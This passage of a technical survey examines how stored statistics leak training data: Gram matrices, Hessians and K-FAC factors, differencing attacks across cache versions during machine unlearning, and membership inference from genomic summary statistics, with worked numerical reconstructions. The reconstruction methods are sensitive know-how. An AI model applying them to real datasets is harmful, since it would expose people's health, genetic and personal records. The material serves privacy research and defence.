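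When a covariance matrix, which is a Gram matrix of centred data, has low rank, an attacker can narrow the search for the original records, because every centred record lies in the small space spanned by the data's main directions. *Geometric Knowledge-Guided Localized Global Distribution Alignment for Federated Learning* (2025) instead treats low rank as a protection, arguing that a covariance matrix is insufficient for reconstruction partly because its rank is usually low and it therefore shows only those main directions. The paper argues more convincingly that averaging over many clients hides each client's contribution.

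### Solving for one secret column

An attacker often already knows most of a person's record and wants only one sensitive fact. Suppose three people are aged 30, 41 and 57, and an operator has stored the total age of those who have a certain illness. If the total is 87, the people aged 30 and 57 are ill, because no other combination gives that sum. A single equation is enough to find three unknown answers here because each answer can only be yes or no.

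Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, study this problem in general. Let $s$ be the list of secret answers, coded as zeros and ones. Many statistics provide equations of the form $As \approx z$, in which the attacker knows $A$ and $z$. The attacker finds the best solution by least squares and rounds each entry to 0 or 1. If there are $m$ equations, each with an error of at most $\beta$, the number of wrong answers is at most

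$$\frac{4m\beta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $A$, a measure of how well the equations distinguish between different answers. If $\sigma^2 = m$ and the errors are no larger than 10, the attacker gets at most 400 answers wrong. For 10,000 people, that means at least 96 per cent are right. An exact cache has no errors beyond rounding, so the attacker recovers every answer if the equations are independent and there are at least as many of them as people.

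The target moments $X^Ts$ give one equation per feature. With 512 features and 50,000 records, there are far too few equations to recover the labels by least squares. But analytic continual learning sometimes uses 10,000 features, and if such a learner had 5,000 training records, an attacker who knew the inputs could normally solve for every label.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that a reconstruction attack needs fewer attributes when the published statistics cover combinations of attributes. If an organisation publishes how the secret answer relates to every group of $k$ attributes, the attack needs about $n^{1/k}$ attributes for $n$ people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 people, that is roughly 10,000 attributes when $k = 1$ (the ordinary moments) but only about 100 when $k = 2$. An operator whose model includes products of pairs of attributes would store the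 $k = 2$ statistics.

They also extend the attack to linear and logistic regression. At the minimum of the loss, the per-record gradients add up to zero. Since each secret answer is 0 or 1, each gradient can take only two values, and the sum becomes a linear equation in the answers:

$$\sum_i \Big(g_i(0) + s_i\,\big[g_i(1) - g_i(0)\big]\Big) = 0$$

This idea also applies to a stored gradient. If training stops before the minimum, the right-hand side is the summed gradient $G$ instead of zero, and the cache contains $G$. For a yes-or-no classifier with 11 million parameters and 50,000 training images, someone who knows the images but not the labels would have 11 million equations for 50,000 unknowns. Recovering labels could therefore be much easier than recovering images. Batch normalisation, rounding and nearly identical equations could still make the attack fail, and nobody appears to have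 tried it on a stored gradient of this kind. The model already predicts most of its training labels correctly, so the attacker would learn most about the people whose labels the model gets wrong.

### Genetic data from pairwise correlations

The best-known recovery of real records from pairwise statistics involves DNA. A genome-wide association study compares people with and without a disease to find differences at single positions in the genome, called SNPs. Most SNPs have two versions, which researchers code as 0 and 1. Studies often publish $r^2$, the squared correlation between two SNPs, for thousands of pairs.

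Wang, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Your Identity and Disease from Research Papers*, turn these correlations back into DNA sequences in three steps. They start from SNPs whose frequencies the study reports and use the correlations to work out the other frequencies. They have to combine many correlations because a single statistic is usually ambiguous. In one population, for example, 80 different frequencies were consistent with the same p-value of 0.01. With 200 people and $r^2$ values rounded to two decimal places, they recovered all the single-SNP frequencies.

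Next they calculate how often each pair of versions occurs together. Suppose that there are ten sequences, of which six have a 0 at one SNP and seven have a 0 at another. If $c$ sequences have a 0 at both, then

$$r^2 = \frac{(10c - 6 \times 7)^2}{6 \times 4 \times 7 \times 3}$$

If the study reports 0.13, then $c$ must be 5, because no other whole number gives that value after rounding. The pair counts form the Gram matrix of the sequences, and the last step of the attack uses integer programming to find sequences that match this matrix. Wang and colleagues report that the attack could in some cases recover the SNPs of hundreds of participants.

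The attack works on haplotypes, the separate sequences a person inherits from each parent. Many older studies used genotypes, which combine the two sequences, and Wang and colleagues left attacks on genotypes for future work. The results carry over to cached moments of binary data, but less directly to continuous features, where totals do not have to be whole numbers. Later research, including *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, has also used summary statistics to reconstruct genomes in beacons, services that tell researchers whether a dataset contains a particular genetic variant.

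### Two products of the Jacobian

For a neural network, the Jacobian takes the place of the feature table. Stacking the Jacobians of all $n$ records gives a matrix $J$ with one row for each output of each record and one column for each parameter. An operator can compute either $J^\top J$ or $JJ^\top$, and the choice matters a great deal for privacy.

The $d \times d$ matrix $J^TJ$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, sums the records' contributions. It is the Gauss-Newton matrix for half the squared error, and multiplying $J$ on the left by a rotation matrix does not change it.

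If the model has one output, the record-sized product $JJ^T$ has one row per record. Each entry compares two records, so the matrix reveals which people are similar and whether any record appears twice. In a linear model, entry $(i, j)$ is the product $x_i^Tx_j$. If each record has ten features, an attacker who knows ten linearly independent records can recover any other record exactly by solving the ten linear equations given by its entries with the known records. The operator can delete a person by removing one row and one column, but until then the matrix has a separate entry comparing that person with each other person.

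An operator might choose to store $JJ^T$ because it is often smaller than $J^TJ$. For a one-output network with 11 million parameters and 50,000 records, $JJ^T$ has 2.5 billion entries, while $J^TJ$ has more than 100 trillion. At four bytes per entry, $JJ^T$ takes about 10 gigabytes, which is practical to store. For privacy purposes, it should be grouped with the correction vectors of Qiao and colleagues rather than with the sums.

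The distinction can be less clear in methods that store a square root of the Hessian. In *FedNS* (2024), each client computes a square root that has one row per record. For a linear model, this matrix is the data table with each record multiplied by a weight. The client then multiplies the matrix by a random matrix with fewer rows and uploads the result, so each uploaded row is a random mixture of records.

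### What shared Hessians reveal

For a linear model, the Hessian is a Gram matrix in which some records count more than others:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_i x_i^T$$

The weight $w_i$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output for that record. In logistic regression it is $q_i(1-q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the predicted probability. A record with a prediction of 0.5 has about 25 times the weight of one with a prediction of 0.99, so people with the most uncertain predictions contribute most.

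These weights can help an attacker who also has the model. The four-patient tables in the hospital example have the same Gram matrix but usually different Hessians. The Hessian entry for the first two attributes is the weight of pattern 111 in one table and the weight of pattern 110 in the other. The two weights normally differ if the third attribute affects the prediction, and the attacker can calculate both.

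Hessians computed at different parameters can reveal even more, because the weights change while the records stay the same. Take two records, (1, 2) and (1, 5), in which the first feature is the constant 1 that many models include. If their weights are 0.2 and 0.1 in one Hessian and 0.1 and 0.2 in the other, then

$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 3.3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 5.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H_1H_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.5 \\ 5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

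The last matrix doubles (1, 2) and halves (1, 5). Vectors that a matrix only stretches or shrinks are its eigenvectors, and any numerical software can find them. Here they point in the directions of the two records, and the constant 1 in each record fixes its size. This simple method works only if there are no more records than features and each record has a different ratio of weights.

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses the same structure to steal a model. The attack queries part of a transformer to estimate several Hessians with respect to the input, each a differently weighted sum over the same directions, which are the network's weights. One complete Hessian for a 64-dimensional input takes 8,193 queries. The attack recovers no training records, so it supports the concern about Hessians of linear models only by analogy.

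Direct evidence would most likely come from work on federated Newton methods, in which clients send curvature as well as gradients to a server. Developers of these methods often describe shared Hessians as dangerous, but they have mostly tried to avoid sharing them instead of testing what they reveal. *FedNew* (Elgabli, Ben Issaid and colleagues, 2022) notes that the Hessian in linear regression is the Gram matrix of the client's data. It also claims that the Hessian's eigenvalues can reveal important information about input images, citing *Accurate Image Analysis of the Retina Using Hessian Matrix* (Yin, Ng and colleagues, 2014). That paper does not support the claim, because its Hessian contains the second derivatives of an image's brightness, used to find blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and is unrelated to the Hessian of a training loss. *Federated Cubic Regularized Newton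 Learning with Sparsification-amplified Differential Privacy* (2024) makes the same claim.

Elgabli and colleagues propose a method that sends a combination of the gradient, the Hessian and another hidden variable. They prove that it protects privacy by noting that one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Their definition of privacy is weak because it requires only that nobody can derive the input uniquely, so the Gram matrix of real-valued data would also pass. They do not attempt to invert a Hessian, and two Hessians would not be enough for the eigenvector method in their experiments, because each client had more records than features (for example, 160 records with 99 features).

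Two related papers identify a more definite leak. *Basis Matters* (2021) describes a way to reduce communication in which clients give the server their feature vectors and then send only the changing weights. This requires every client to reveal its training data. *FedNL* (2021) criticises an earlier method for the same reason and sends compressed updates to the Hessian instead. That avoids handing over the records directly, but it does not prove that they can't be recovered from the updates.

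Developers still disagree about whether clients should share such matrices. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (2026) has clients send their Gram matrix and target moments once, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 38, and proposes adding noise for privacy. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) instead moves all the curvature calculations to the server, mainly because matrices with $d^2$ entries take a lot of computation and bandwidth.

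### Kronecker factors

K-FAC's compressed curvature brings the Gram matrix into deep networks. For a fully connected layer with input $a$ and error signal $\delta$, the per-record gradient is $\delta a^T$. The product of this gradient with itself, averaged over the records, is a large matrix that K-FAC approximates with two small ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^T \otimes \delta\delta^T\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^T\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^T\big]$$

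The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. Averaging the two parts separately discards the link between each input and its error signal. The input factor is still a Gram matrix divided by the number of records, so an operator who knows that number can recover the Gram matrix.

For MNIST images and a fully connected first layer, whose inputs are the images themselves, the input factor has 307,720 distinct entries, about as many numbers as 390 images contain. By the rotation argument, most images in a sum over 60,000 are protected, but images with rare features remain exposed. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are usually blank. If only one training image had a mark at a certain border pixel, the matching row of the Gram matrix would be that whole image multiplied by the brightness of the mark. The attacker could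 recover the image by dividing the row by the square root of its diagonal entry, which equals that brightness.

Later layers have the same weakness when they use ReLU, because many features are then exactly zero. If a neuron is active for only one record, its row in the next layer's input factor reveals all the features that this record passed to that layer. This resembles the leak from gradients when a single record activates a neuron, but it does not depend on the record's error signal, so a record that the model predicts perfectly would be just as exposed.

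Convolutional layers are safer in this respect. *Taming the Instability* (2026), which uses K-FAC in federated learning, cuts each image into small overlapping patches and computes the input factor with each patch as a separate row. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, the factor has only 378 distinct entries, while one CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. The method computes each client's factor from a single mini-batch and smooths it over time, so in a fully connected layer the factor would cover far fewer records than one computed once from the whole training set.

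K-FAC also makes it harder to hide one client's contribution. Cryptographic protocols can let a server learn only the sum of what clients send, but *FedFisher* (2024) notes that adding K-FAC matrices does not preserve their Kronecker form. The server therefore needs each client's factors separately, or the clients must use a cruder approximation.

### Evidence for deep networks

Neither the rotation argument nor the attacks on linear models show whether someone can recover records from the curvature matrix of a whole deep network. A rotated Jacobian is usually not the Jacobian of any real set of inputs, because each row would have to be one the network produces for an actual record. The infinitely many rotated Jacobians may therefore correspond to very few possible datasets.

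As with gradients, counting equations does not settle whether records can be recovered. The curvature matrix of the small network that Qiao and colleagues tested has about five times as many distinct entries as the MNIST training images have pixel values, but solving those equations would be much harder than for a linear model. Wynne's analysis suggests that wider and deeper networks expose more about their training data, since their per-record gradients depend on more features, but it does not include a method for extracting that information from a stored matrix. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that recovers training records from a deep network's Hessian, Gauss-Newton matrix or Kronecker factors.

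The evidence is better for the features a deep network computes. *Parametric Feature Transfer* (2024) tested what a participant in federated learning could reconstruct from another participant's shared features. The attacker trained a generative model on pairs of features and images from similar data, then applied it to the shared features. Given individual feature vectors, the model produced close copies of private training images. The attack failed when the participant shared only a Gaussian mixture, which describes the features by the averages and spread of several groups. The attacker then had to draw artificial features from the mixture, and the resulting images did not resemble the training images.

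This supports the view that aggregate feature statistics are much safer than individual feature vectors for typical records. But the attacker only sampled from the statistics and did not try to isolate anyone. If a row of a Gram matrix is one person's feature vector, the attacker can apply the successful version of the attack directly to that row.

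## What successive versions of a statistic reveal

A sum over 50,000 people hides most individual contributions from an attacker who has only one version of it. An attacker who has the versions from before and after a deletion can subtract one from the other, which is called a differencing attack, to get the sum over the deleted records alone. That sum may be one person's contribution.

### A deletion in numbers

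Suppose that a clinic predicts patients' bills from their number of visits. It has four patients, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 visits and bills of 0, 1, 2 and 13 (in hundreds of euros). Each feature vector is a constant 1 followed by the number of visits. When the patient with three visits asks for deletion, the operator subtracts that patient's terms from the stored moments:

$$X^TX:\ \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\6&14\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^TY:\ \begin{pmatrix}16\\44\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}3\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

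Someone with both versions can undo the deletion by subtracting one from the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&9\end{pmatrix}\ \text{ and }\ \begin{pmatrix}13\\39\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of the matrix is the patient's feature vector, (1, 3), and the first entry of the other difference is the bill, 13. The records of patients who stay cancel out, so a million patients would give no more protection than four. In general, the first difference is $xx^T$, where $x$ is the patient's feature vector. If the features include no constant, dividing a row by the square root of its diagonal entry gives $x$ up to its sign.

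Rounding offers a little protection. If 50,000 records contribute equally to a total, storing the total in single precision shifts it by at most 0.3 per cent of one record's contribution, which hides almost nothing. Half precision can shift it by 24 times one record's contribution. But operators need accurate totals to delete records accurately, so He and Zhang keep ADE's moments in double precision, and that accuracy also helps an attacker.

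The same is true of gradients if both sums use the same parameters. Suppose the clinic stops training early, when the model predicts two hundred euros per visit, and the loss is half the squared error. The summed gradient is (−4, −16) with the fourth patient and (3, 5) without. The difference, (−7, −21), is the patient's exact gradient. Dividing it by its first entry gives (1, 3). The first entry is the prediction minus the bill, and the prediction was 6, so the bill was 13.

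If the operator computes the second gradient at new parameters $w'$, the difference also includes the change in everyone else's gradients:

$$G(w) - G'(w') \approx g_u(w) - H_R\,(w' - w)$$

where $g_u$ is the deleted record's gradient and $H_R$ the Hessian of the retain set. Retraining the clinic's model on the other three patients gives a perfect fit and a summed gradient of zero. The difference between the two caches is then (−4, −16), which wrongly suggests four visits. An attacker who knows $H_R$ can correct this in a linear model. RELOAD resets a tenth of a network's parameters and retrains the rest, so the approximation would probably fail. Two backups of its cache should therefore reveal less than two backups of feature moments.

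Curvature matrices fall between these cases. If the operator of a linear model deletes a record from a stored Hessian by subtracting the record's second derivatives, the old and new versions differ by a multiple of $xx^T$, where $x$ is the record's input vector. K-FAC's input factors are averages, so an attacker must multiply each version by its number of records before subtracting. In the first layer, where the inputs don't depend on the parameters, the result is $xx^T$ for the deleted image.

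### The attack and the deletion are the same subtraction

When RELOAD subtracts the retain set's gradient from the cache, it carries out a differencing attack on the forget set. An operator who keeps this step cannot hide the result from the staff who run it. If a log or checkpoint saves the retain set's gradient alongside the old cache, anyone who finds both can repeat the subtraction.

Whether RELOAD meets the practical standard of partially-blind unlearning therefore depends on who is trying to recover the records. An outside thief would have only a gradient summed over the whole training set, but an employee who also has the retain set may be able to isolate a single record's gradient.

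With ADE, an attacker who copies the cache before and after the update recovers the forget set's moments without having seen the forget set.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

An insider with the retain set sometimes needs no cache. If training reached an exact minimum, the gradients of all the records sum to zero. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large parameters, they sum to $-\lambda \hat w$, which anyone can calculate from the model. In either case, the insider can compute the retained records' gradients and subtract them from the known sum to get the missing record's gradient.

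At the exact minimum, the clinic's model predicts $-2 + 4 \times \text{visits}$. The three retained patients' gradients add up to (3, 9), so the deleted patient's gradient must be (−3, −9). Dividing −9 by −3 again gives three visits, for which the model predicts 10, and the first entry, −3, shows that this prediction was 3 too low.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study this attacker in general. Their informed adversary knows the model's parameters, the training algorithm and every training record except one. For linear, ridge and logistic regression with a constant feature, they show that the last record follows from a formula. Let $v$ be $\lambda\hat w$ plus the sum of the known records' gradients, and let $v_1$ be its entry for the constant. Then

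$$x = \frac{v}{v_1}, \qquad y = q + v_1$$

where $q$ is the model's prediction for $x$. (The paper's printed formula for $y$ contains a slip: without a penalty, it makes the label equal to the prediction.) The attack works whether or not the model overfits, and fails only if the model predicts the unknown record perfectly, because $v_1$ is then zero.

Balle and colleagues consider an adversary who knows every training record but one. They call this unrealistic, but use it because a defence that stops such an adversary also stops weaker ones. For stored statistics, the adversary is quite realistic. RELOAD's operator must keep the whole retain set, so after a single deletion request its staff know every training record except the deleted one.

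Deep networks rarely reach an exact minimum, so Balle and colleagues attack them differently. The adversary trains thousands of models, each on the known records plus a different extra one, and then trains another network to reconstruct the extra record from a model's parameters. On average, the reconstructions were closer to the real image than the most similar image the adversary already had, with a mean squared error of 0.0089 against 0.0232 on MNIST and 0.0049 against 0.0291 on CIFAR-10. However, the adversary had to train about 8,000 models to beat the most similar image on MNIST, and the attack failed on both datasets when the adversary didn't know the model's initial parameters.

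When training stops early, an adversary with a cached gradient would avoid most of this work. They would need only one pass over the known records to find the missing record's gradient, without extra models or knowledge of the starting parameters.

### One stored matrix and two published models

Someone without the retain set can do something similar with a Gram matrix. Let $H = X^TX$ for a linear regression trained to its exact minimum. The old parameters satisfy $H\hat w = X^Ty$, and the parameters after deletion satisfy $(H - xx^T)\,w' = X^Ty - xy_u$, where $x$ and $y_u$ are the deleted record's features and target. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

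$$H(w' - \hat w) = x\,(x^Tw' - y_u)$$

Anyone with the stored matrix and the two models can compute the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the deleted person's feature vector multiplied by a number. In the clinic, the parameters change from (−2, 4) to (0, 1), a difference of (2, −3). Multiplying this difference by the old matrix gives (−10, −30), which is −10 times (1, 3). The new model predicts 3 for that patient, which is 10 too low, so the bill was 13.

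The attack also works with the matrix computed after the deletion, so destroying the old cache doesn't prevent it. A single stolen copy is enough if the operator publishes its models without noise.

An attacker without the matrix could estimate it from similar data. According to *DRAUN*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* that attackers can reconstruct deleted records exactly, even from models as simple as linear regression. Even if a simple model reveals little about anyone on its own, updating it may expose a person.

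### Comparing two models from outside

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of what the versions of a model from before and after a deletion together reveal about the deleted record. The attacker has a candidate record and can only query the models. The attacker submits the record to both versions and passes their confidence in each class to a classifier, which predicts whether the record was in the first training set but not the second. To train this classifier, the attacker builds many imitation models on similar data and deletes records from them.

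In the main tests, each target model was trained on 5,000 records, and the operator deleted one record by retraining the model from scratch without it. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record that was never in the training set. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data and model | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
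| Insta-NY (169 categorical features), logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Adult (census records), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Adult, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The deletions were perfect in the usual sense, since the second model in each pair was trained without the record. For the first two models in the table, the original revealed essentially nothing about membership, and the deletion created the leak. The last two rows show that deletion doesn't always create one. The attack was weaker against SISA, which averages the predictions of several models and changes only one of them after a deletion.

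An attacker who can read the parameters can try to reconstruct the deleted record instead of testing a candidate. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, estimate the deleted record's gradient by subtracting the new parameters from the old ones. They then search for an image whose gradient points in the same direction, as Geiping and colleagues did.

How well a deleted record can be reconstructed depends on how the operator deletes it. One of the two methods tested takes a single step along the record's gradient, so the models before and after deletion differ by that gradient multiplied by the step size. Reconstructions from this method showed recognisable objects. The other method, retraining, introduces randomness that obscures the gradient, and the reconstructions were poor unless the training set was tiny. With eight training images, the average LPIPS scores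 (lower means a closer match) were 0.339 for retraining and 0.319 for the single step.

Several cache-based methods also update the model by a formula, so comparing the models before and after a deletion can reveal information about the deleted record. In Qiao and colleagues' method, deleting a record changes the published model by exactly that record's correction vector plus noise. Without the noise, anyone with both models could recover the vector by subtraction. The Newton step changes the model by the deleted record's gradient multiplied by an inverse Hessian. RELOAD should be harder to attack from outside because it finishes by training on the retain set after the gradient step.

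Hu and colleagues found some support for this when they trained the updated model briefly on 100 additional images. At one learning rate, the extra training raised the average LPIPS to 0.50, which they treat as the point where reconstructions become too blurred to be useful. They say their defences reduce accuracy too much, but in this test the model's accuracy was 17 per cent higher than without the extra training.

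They also tested what ordinary users could learn by querying the models. For each class, the attacker prepares a few artificial images that the original model classifies with near certainty, then looks for the class whose confidence falls most after the deletion. With about 50 training images per class and half of one class deleted, the attack identified the right class in all ten cases for single-step deletion and in seven for retraining. With only about five images deleted, it was right in nine cases for single-step deletion and three for retraining.

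### Comparing versions in federated unlearning

In federated unlearning, the client usually deletes its data locally and returns an updated model, so the server has the model from before and after the deletion. *DRAUN* attacks this update. Some clients take a gradient step that raises the loss on the deleted data. Others combine this with a step that lowers the loss on retained data, so the difference between the two models reflects both sets. *DRAUN* therefore searches for deleted and retained images at the same time. Because the server doesn't know which method the client used, the attack simulates both types of update at each step and keeps the better match.

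The table shows average LPIPS scores for ten CIFAR-10 images, each deleted on its own. The attacker knew the labels.

| What the client's update uses | Hu and colleagues | *DRAUN* |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data only | 0.135 | 0.151 |
| Deleted data, with a limit on parameter change | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| Deleted and retained data | 0.936 | 0.318 |
| Deleted and retained data, weighted | 0.920 | 0.333 |

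Mixing in retained data defeated the older attack but only weakened the newer one. *DRAUN* also reconstructed two CIFAR-10 images from Newton-type updates of a small, fully connected network. Two images are weak evidence that multiplying a gradient by an inverse Hessian does not reliably hide the training record.

*Verifiably Forgotten?* attacks a proof of deletion in which the client sends an auditor, for each deleted record, the record's gradient at the old model minus its gradient at the new one. Unlike the difference between two versions of a cache, this difference covers a single record at two sets of parameters and doesn't mix in other people's data, so in privacy terms it is closer to a file of per-record vectors. The auditor can obtain such differences for its own images and trains a network to reconstruct the images from them.

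The attack reconstructed 1,000 deleted CIFAR-10 images from a small convolutional network, with an average LPIPS of 0.326 after retraining and 0.362 after approximate deletion. The paper reports an 88 per cent lower squared error than Hu and colleagues, but their figures come from models trained on eight images, so the comparison is not very informative. The paper also wrongly claims a 33 per cent improvement in LPIPS. That figure matches another measure of image quality, and the LPIPS score for approximate deletion was slightly worse than Hu and colleagues' score.

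The proposed defence replaces each difference with a random perpendicular vector that is meant to have the same length. The auditor checks only the length, so the client could send that number instead of the vector.

### What deletions reveal about people who stay

Deleting one person's data can also expose others. Chen and colleagues tested this by applying their attack to records that were in both training sets. The attack did better than one on the original model alone, but its AUC stayed below 0.6.

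*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger leak when the attacker deletes more data. The attacker owns 5 per cent of the training set, asks for its deletion and queries the models from before and after the deletion about other people's records. After retraining, the network stays confident about records it has memorised, but its confidence in unfamiliar records changes more. Using this difference, the attacker correctly classified 91 to 94 per cent of records as members or non-members on CIFAR-10, and 82 per cent on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Half the test records were members, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

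Most of this accuracy does not depend on the deletion. The same method scored 82 to 84 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 69 to 70 per cent on SVHN using only the original model's confidence. The networks had also memorised their training data, classifying 100 per cent of it correctly, compared with 81 to 93 per cent of new images.

The extra accuracy may come partly from having two separately trained models. One ResNet-18 lost 14 points of accuracy on new images after retraining without 5 per cent of its data, which seems too much for the missing data to explain. Training a second model on all the data would show how much of the leak comes from the deletion.

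### Rebuilding a dataset by deleting a few records

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this kind of leak can go in principle, starting with the median. If five people submit the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, publishing the median reveals the 6. If the person who submitted 10 then deletes it, the new median (the lower of the two middle values) is 4, which reveals the number of someone who never asked for deletion.

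Cluster averages can leak in the same way. Suppose a system divides numbers into two clusters and publishes the average of each. An attacker deletes one of their own numbers from the right-hand cluster, which shifts its average and causes one number to move there from the left-hand cluster. If the left-hand cluster had four numbers averaging 5 and now has three averaging 4, its total fell from 20 to 12, so the number that moved was 8. Cohen and colleagues ran this attack on simulated data and found that it exposed several such numbers.

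A median or an exact average is hardly private even before deletions, so the paper also presents a task designed to be safe until deletions begin. The system has a long list of yes-or-no properties and counts how many people in the dataset have each one. It publishes noisy counts for one block of properties at a time, and selects the block based on the number of dummy records in the dataset. A single release satisfies differential privacy.

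The attacker owns the dummy records and deletes some of them to move the system to the next block, continuing until the system has answered every question. Earlier work on reconstruction shows that this many answers determine almost the whole dataset if their typical error is well below the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 for a million people. The task requires answers of that accuracy. If moving to the next block takes 30 deletions and there are 100 blocks, the attacker needs 3,000 dummy records, however many other people are in the dataset. Under the theorem, the number of dummy records needed can grow as slowly as one likes compared with the dataset. For the usual, stricter values of $\delta$, the attacker needs more.

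Any system that keeps answering the task accurately after each deletion has this leak, even one that retrains perfectly. Any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, including deletion-as-control, therefore permits the leak. But the task is artificial, and the theorem does not show that a gradient sum or a Gram matrix leaks in this way.

### Protecting only the people who stay

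Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects people who have not asked for deletion. If the system first publishes $z_0$ and then publishes $z_1, \dots, z_k$ as it deletes the records $u_1, \dots, u_k$, there must be a simulator, a procedure without access to the data, for which

$$\mathrm{Sim}(z_0, u_1, \dots, u_k) \approx (z_0, z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

Anyone who knows only the first release and the deleted records could therefore have produced all the later releases. Stateless algorithms meet this definition automatically, because their later outputs depend only on the first output and the deleted records. An exact sum is the simplest example, since the new sum is the old one minus the deleted record.

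Feature moments over fixed features also qualify. Someone who has the first version and deletes their own records learns nothing new about anyone else from the later versions. RELOAD's cache does not obviously qualify, because the operator computes the new gradient from the retained records at new parameters.

Whether a system meets the definition depends heavily on what the first release contains. Suppose an operator publishes an exact linear regression and keeps its Gram matrix secret. An attacker who deletes one of their own records knows its features and target, so they can use the equation for $H(w' - \hat w)$ to calculate the product of the secret matrix and one known vector. With ten features, ten such deletions are normally enough to calculate the whole matrix. If the operator had published the matrix at the start, the same system would meet the definition, because the deletions would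 reveal nothing new.

The definition also gives no protection to the person who leaves, because the simulator receives the deleted records. Cohen and colleagues accept this, arguing that people can weigh the risk before asking for deletion. In one of their examples, a system adds noise to a total once, publishes it and subtracts each deleted record exactly. If the true total is 30 and the noise is 1.3, the system publishes 31.3. After someone deletes a 10, it publishes 21.3. The difference between the two releases is exactly 10, which reveals the deleted value, although the noise still protects everyone who remains.

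They suggest the same approach for any model that an operator can compute from a modest number of sums. The operator adds noise to the sums once, then subtracts each deleted record's contribution. This would suit feature moments. The error does not grow with the number of deletions, but protecting the deleted people as well requires error that grows with the logarithm of that number.

Checking each version of a cache separately would miss this problem. In another of their examples, a system publishes a random string of bits, say 0110. When someone deletes the record 1010, the system flips the bits at the positions where the record has a 1 and publishes 1100. Each string looks random on its own, but comparing the two reveals the record.

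### Deleting several records at once

When an operator deletes $m$ records together, the difference between the two caches is a sum over all $m$ records. An attacker must separate them, as with a gradient from a batch, which gets harder as $m$ grows. Chen and colleagues found that deleting ten of 5,000 records together lowered the AUC of their attack on logistic regression from 0.972 to 0.842. Hu and colleagues deleted 128 images in one step and showed five readable reconstructions.

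Deleting records in small batches may give no protection. If the clinic deletes the patients with two and three visits together, the moments show that two people left, with visits that sum to 5 and squared visits that sum to 13, which is only possible if they had 2 and 3 visits. The sum of the bills fell by 15 and the sum of visits times bills fell by 43, so their bills were 2 and 13, respectively. Larger batches still expose people with rare features or labels, just as a whole cache does.

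If the operator waits for ten requests before updating the statistic, an attacker who submits nine of them can subtract the contributions of their own records from the difference between the two versions and isolate the tenth person's. A minimum batch size therefore helps only if the operator counts people rather than requests and can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

Privacy depends on the number of deletions between the versions an attacker can obtain, which may differ from the number the operator processes together. Monthly batches give no extra protection to someone who is the only person to leave that month. If the operator updates a cache after every request and backs it up nightly, the backups can isolate anyone who was the only person to leave that day. Keeping fewer backups makes the differences between them cover more people without delaying any deletion, whereas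 waiting for a larger batch leaves each person's data in the model for longer.

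## Whether a statistic shows who was in the data

An attacker needs far less information from a cache for membership inference than for reconstruction, because membership is a single yes-or-no question and every number in the cache is evidence about the answer. One copy of the cache may be enough, without an earlier or later version to compare it with.

Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, argue that preventing reconstruction is too weak a standard of privacy. In their extreme example, an organisation publishes a small random sample of its records. Nobody can rebuild the whole dataset from it, but the people in the sample lose all their privacy.

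### DNA in a mixture

The best-known demonstration comes from forensic science. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) wanted to tell whether a person's DNA was in a mixture of many people's DNA. They measured how common each version of about 500,000 SNPs was in the whole mixture, so they had averages over the contributors but no individual sequences.

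For each SNP $j$, let $M_j$ be the frequency of one version in the mixture and $P_j$ its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. Let $Y_j$ be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the person has no copies, one copy or two copies of that version. The test measures whether the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population:

$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

For example, if the frequency is 0.50 in the population and 0.51 in the mixture, $D_j$ for a person with two copies is $0.50 - 0.49 = 0.01$. This is almost no evidence that the person contributed, since the mixture could differ from the population by that much by chance. But the test averages $D_j$ over all the SNPs, and a contributor's DNA pulls each of the mixture's frequencies slightly towards their own.

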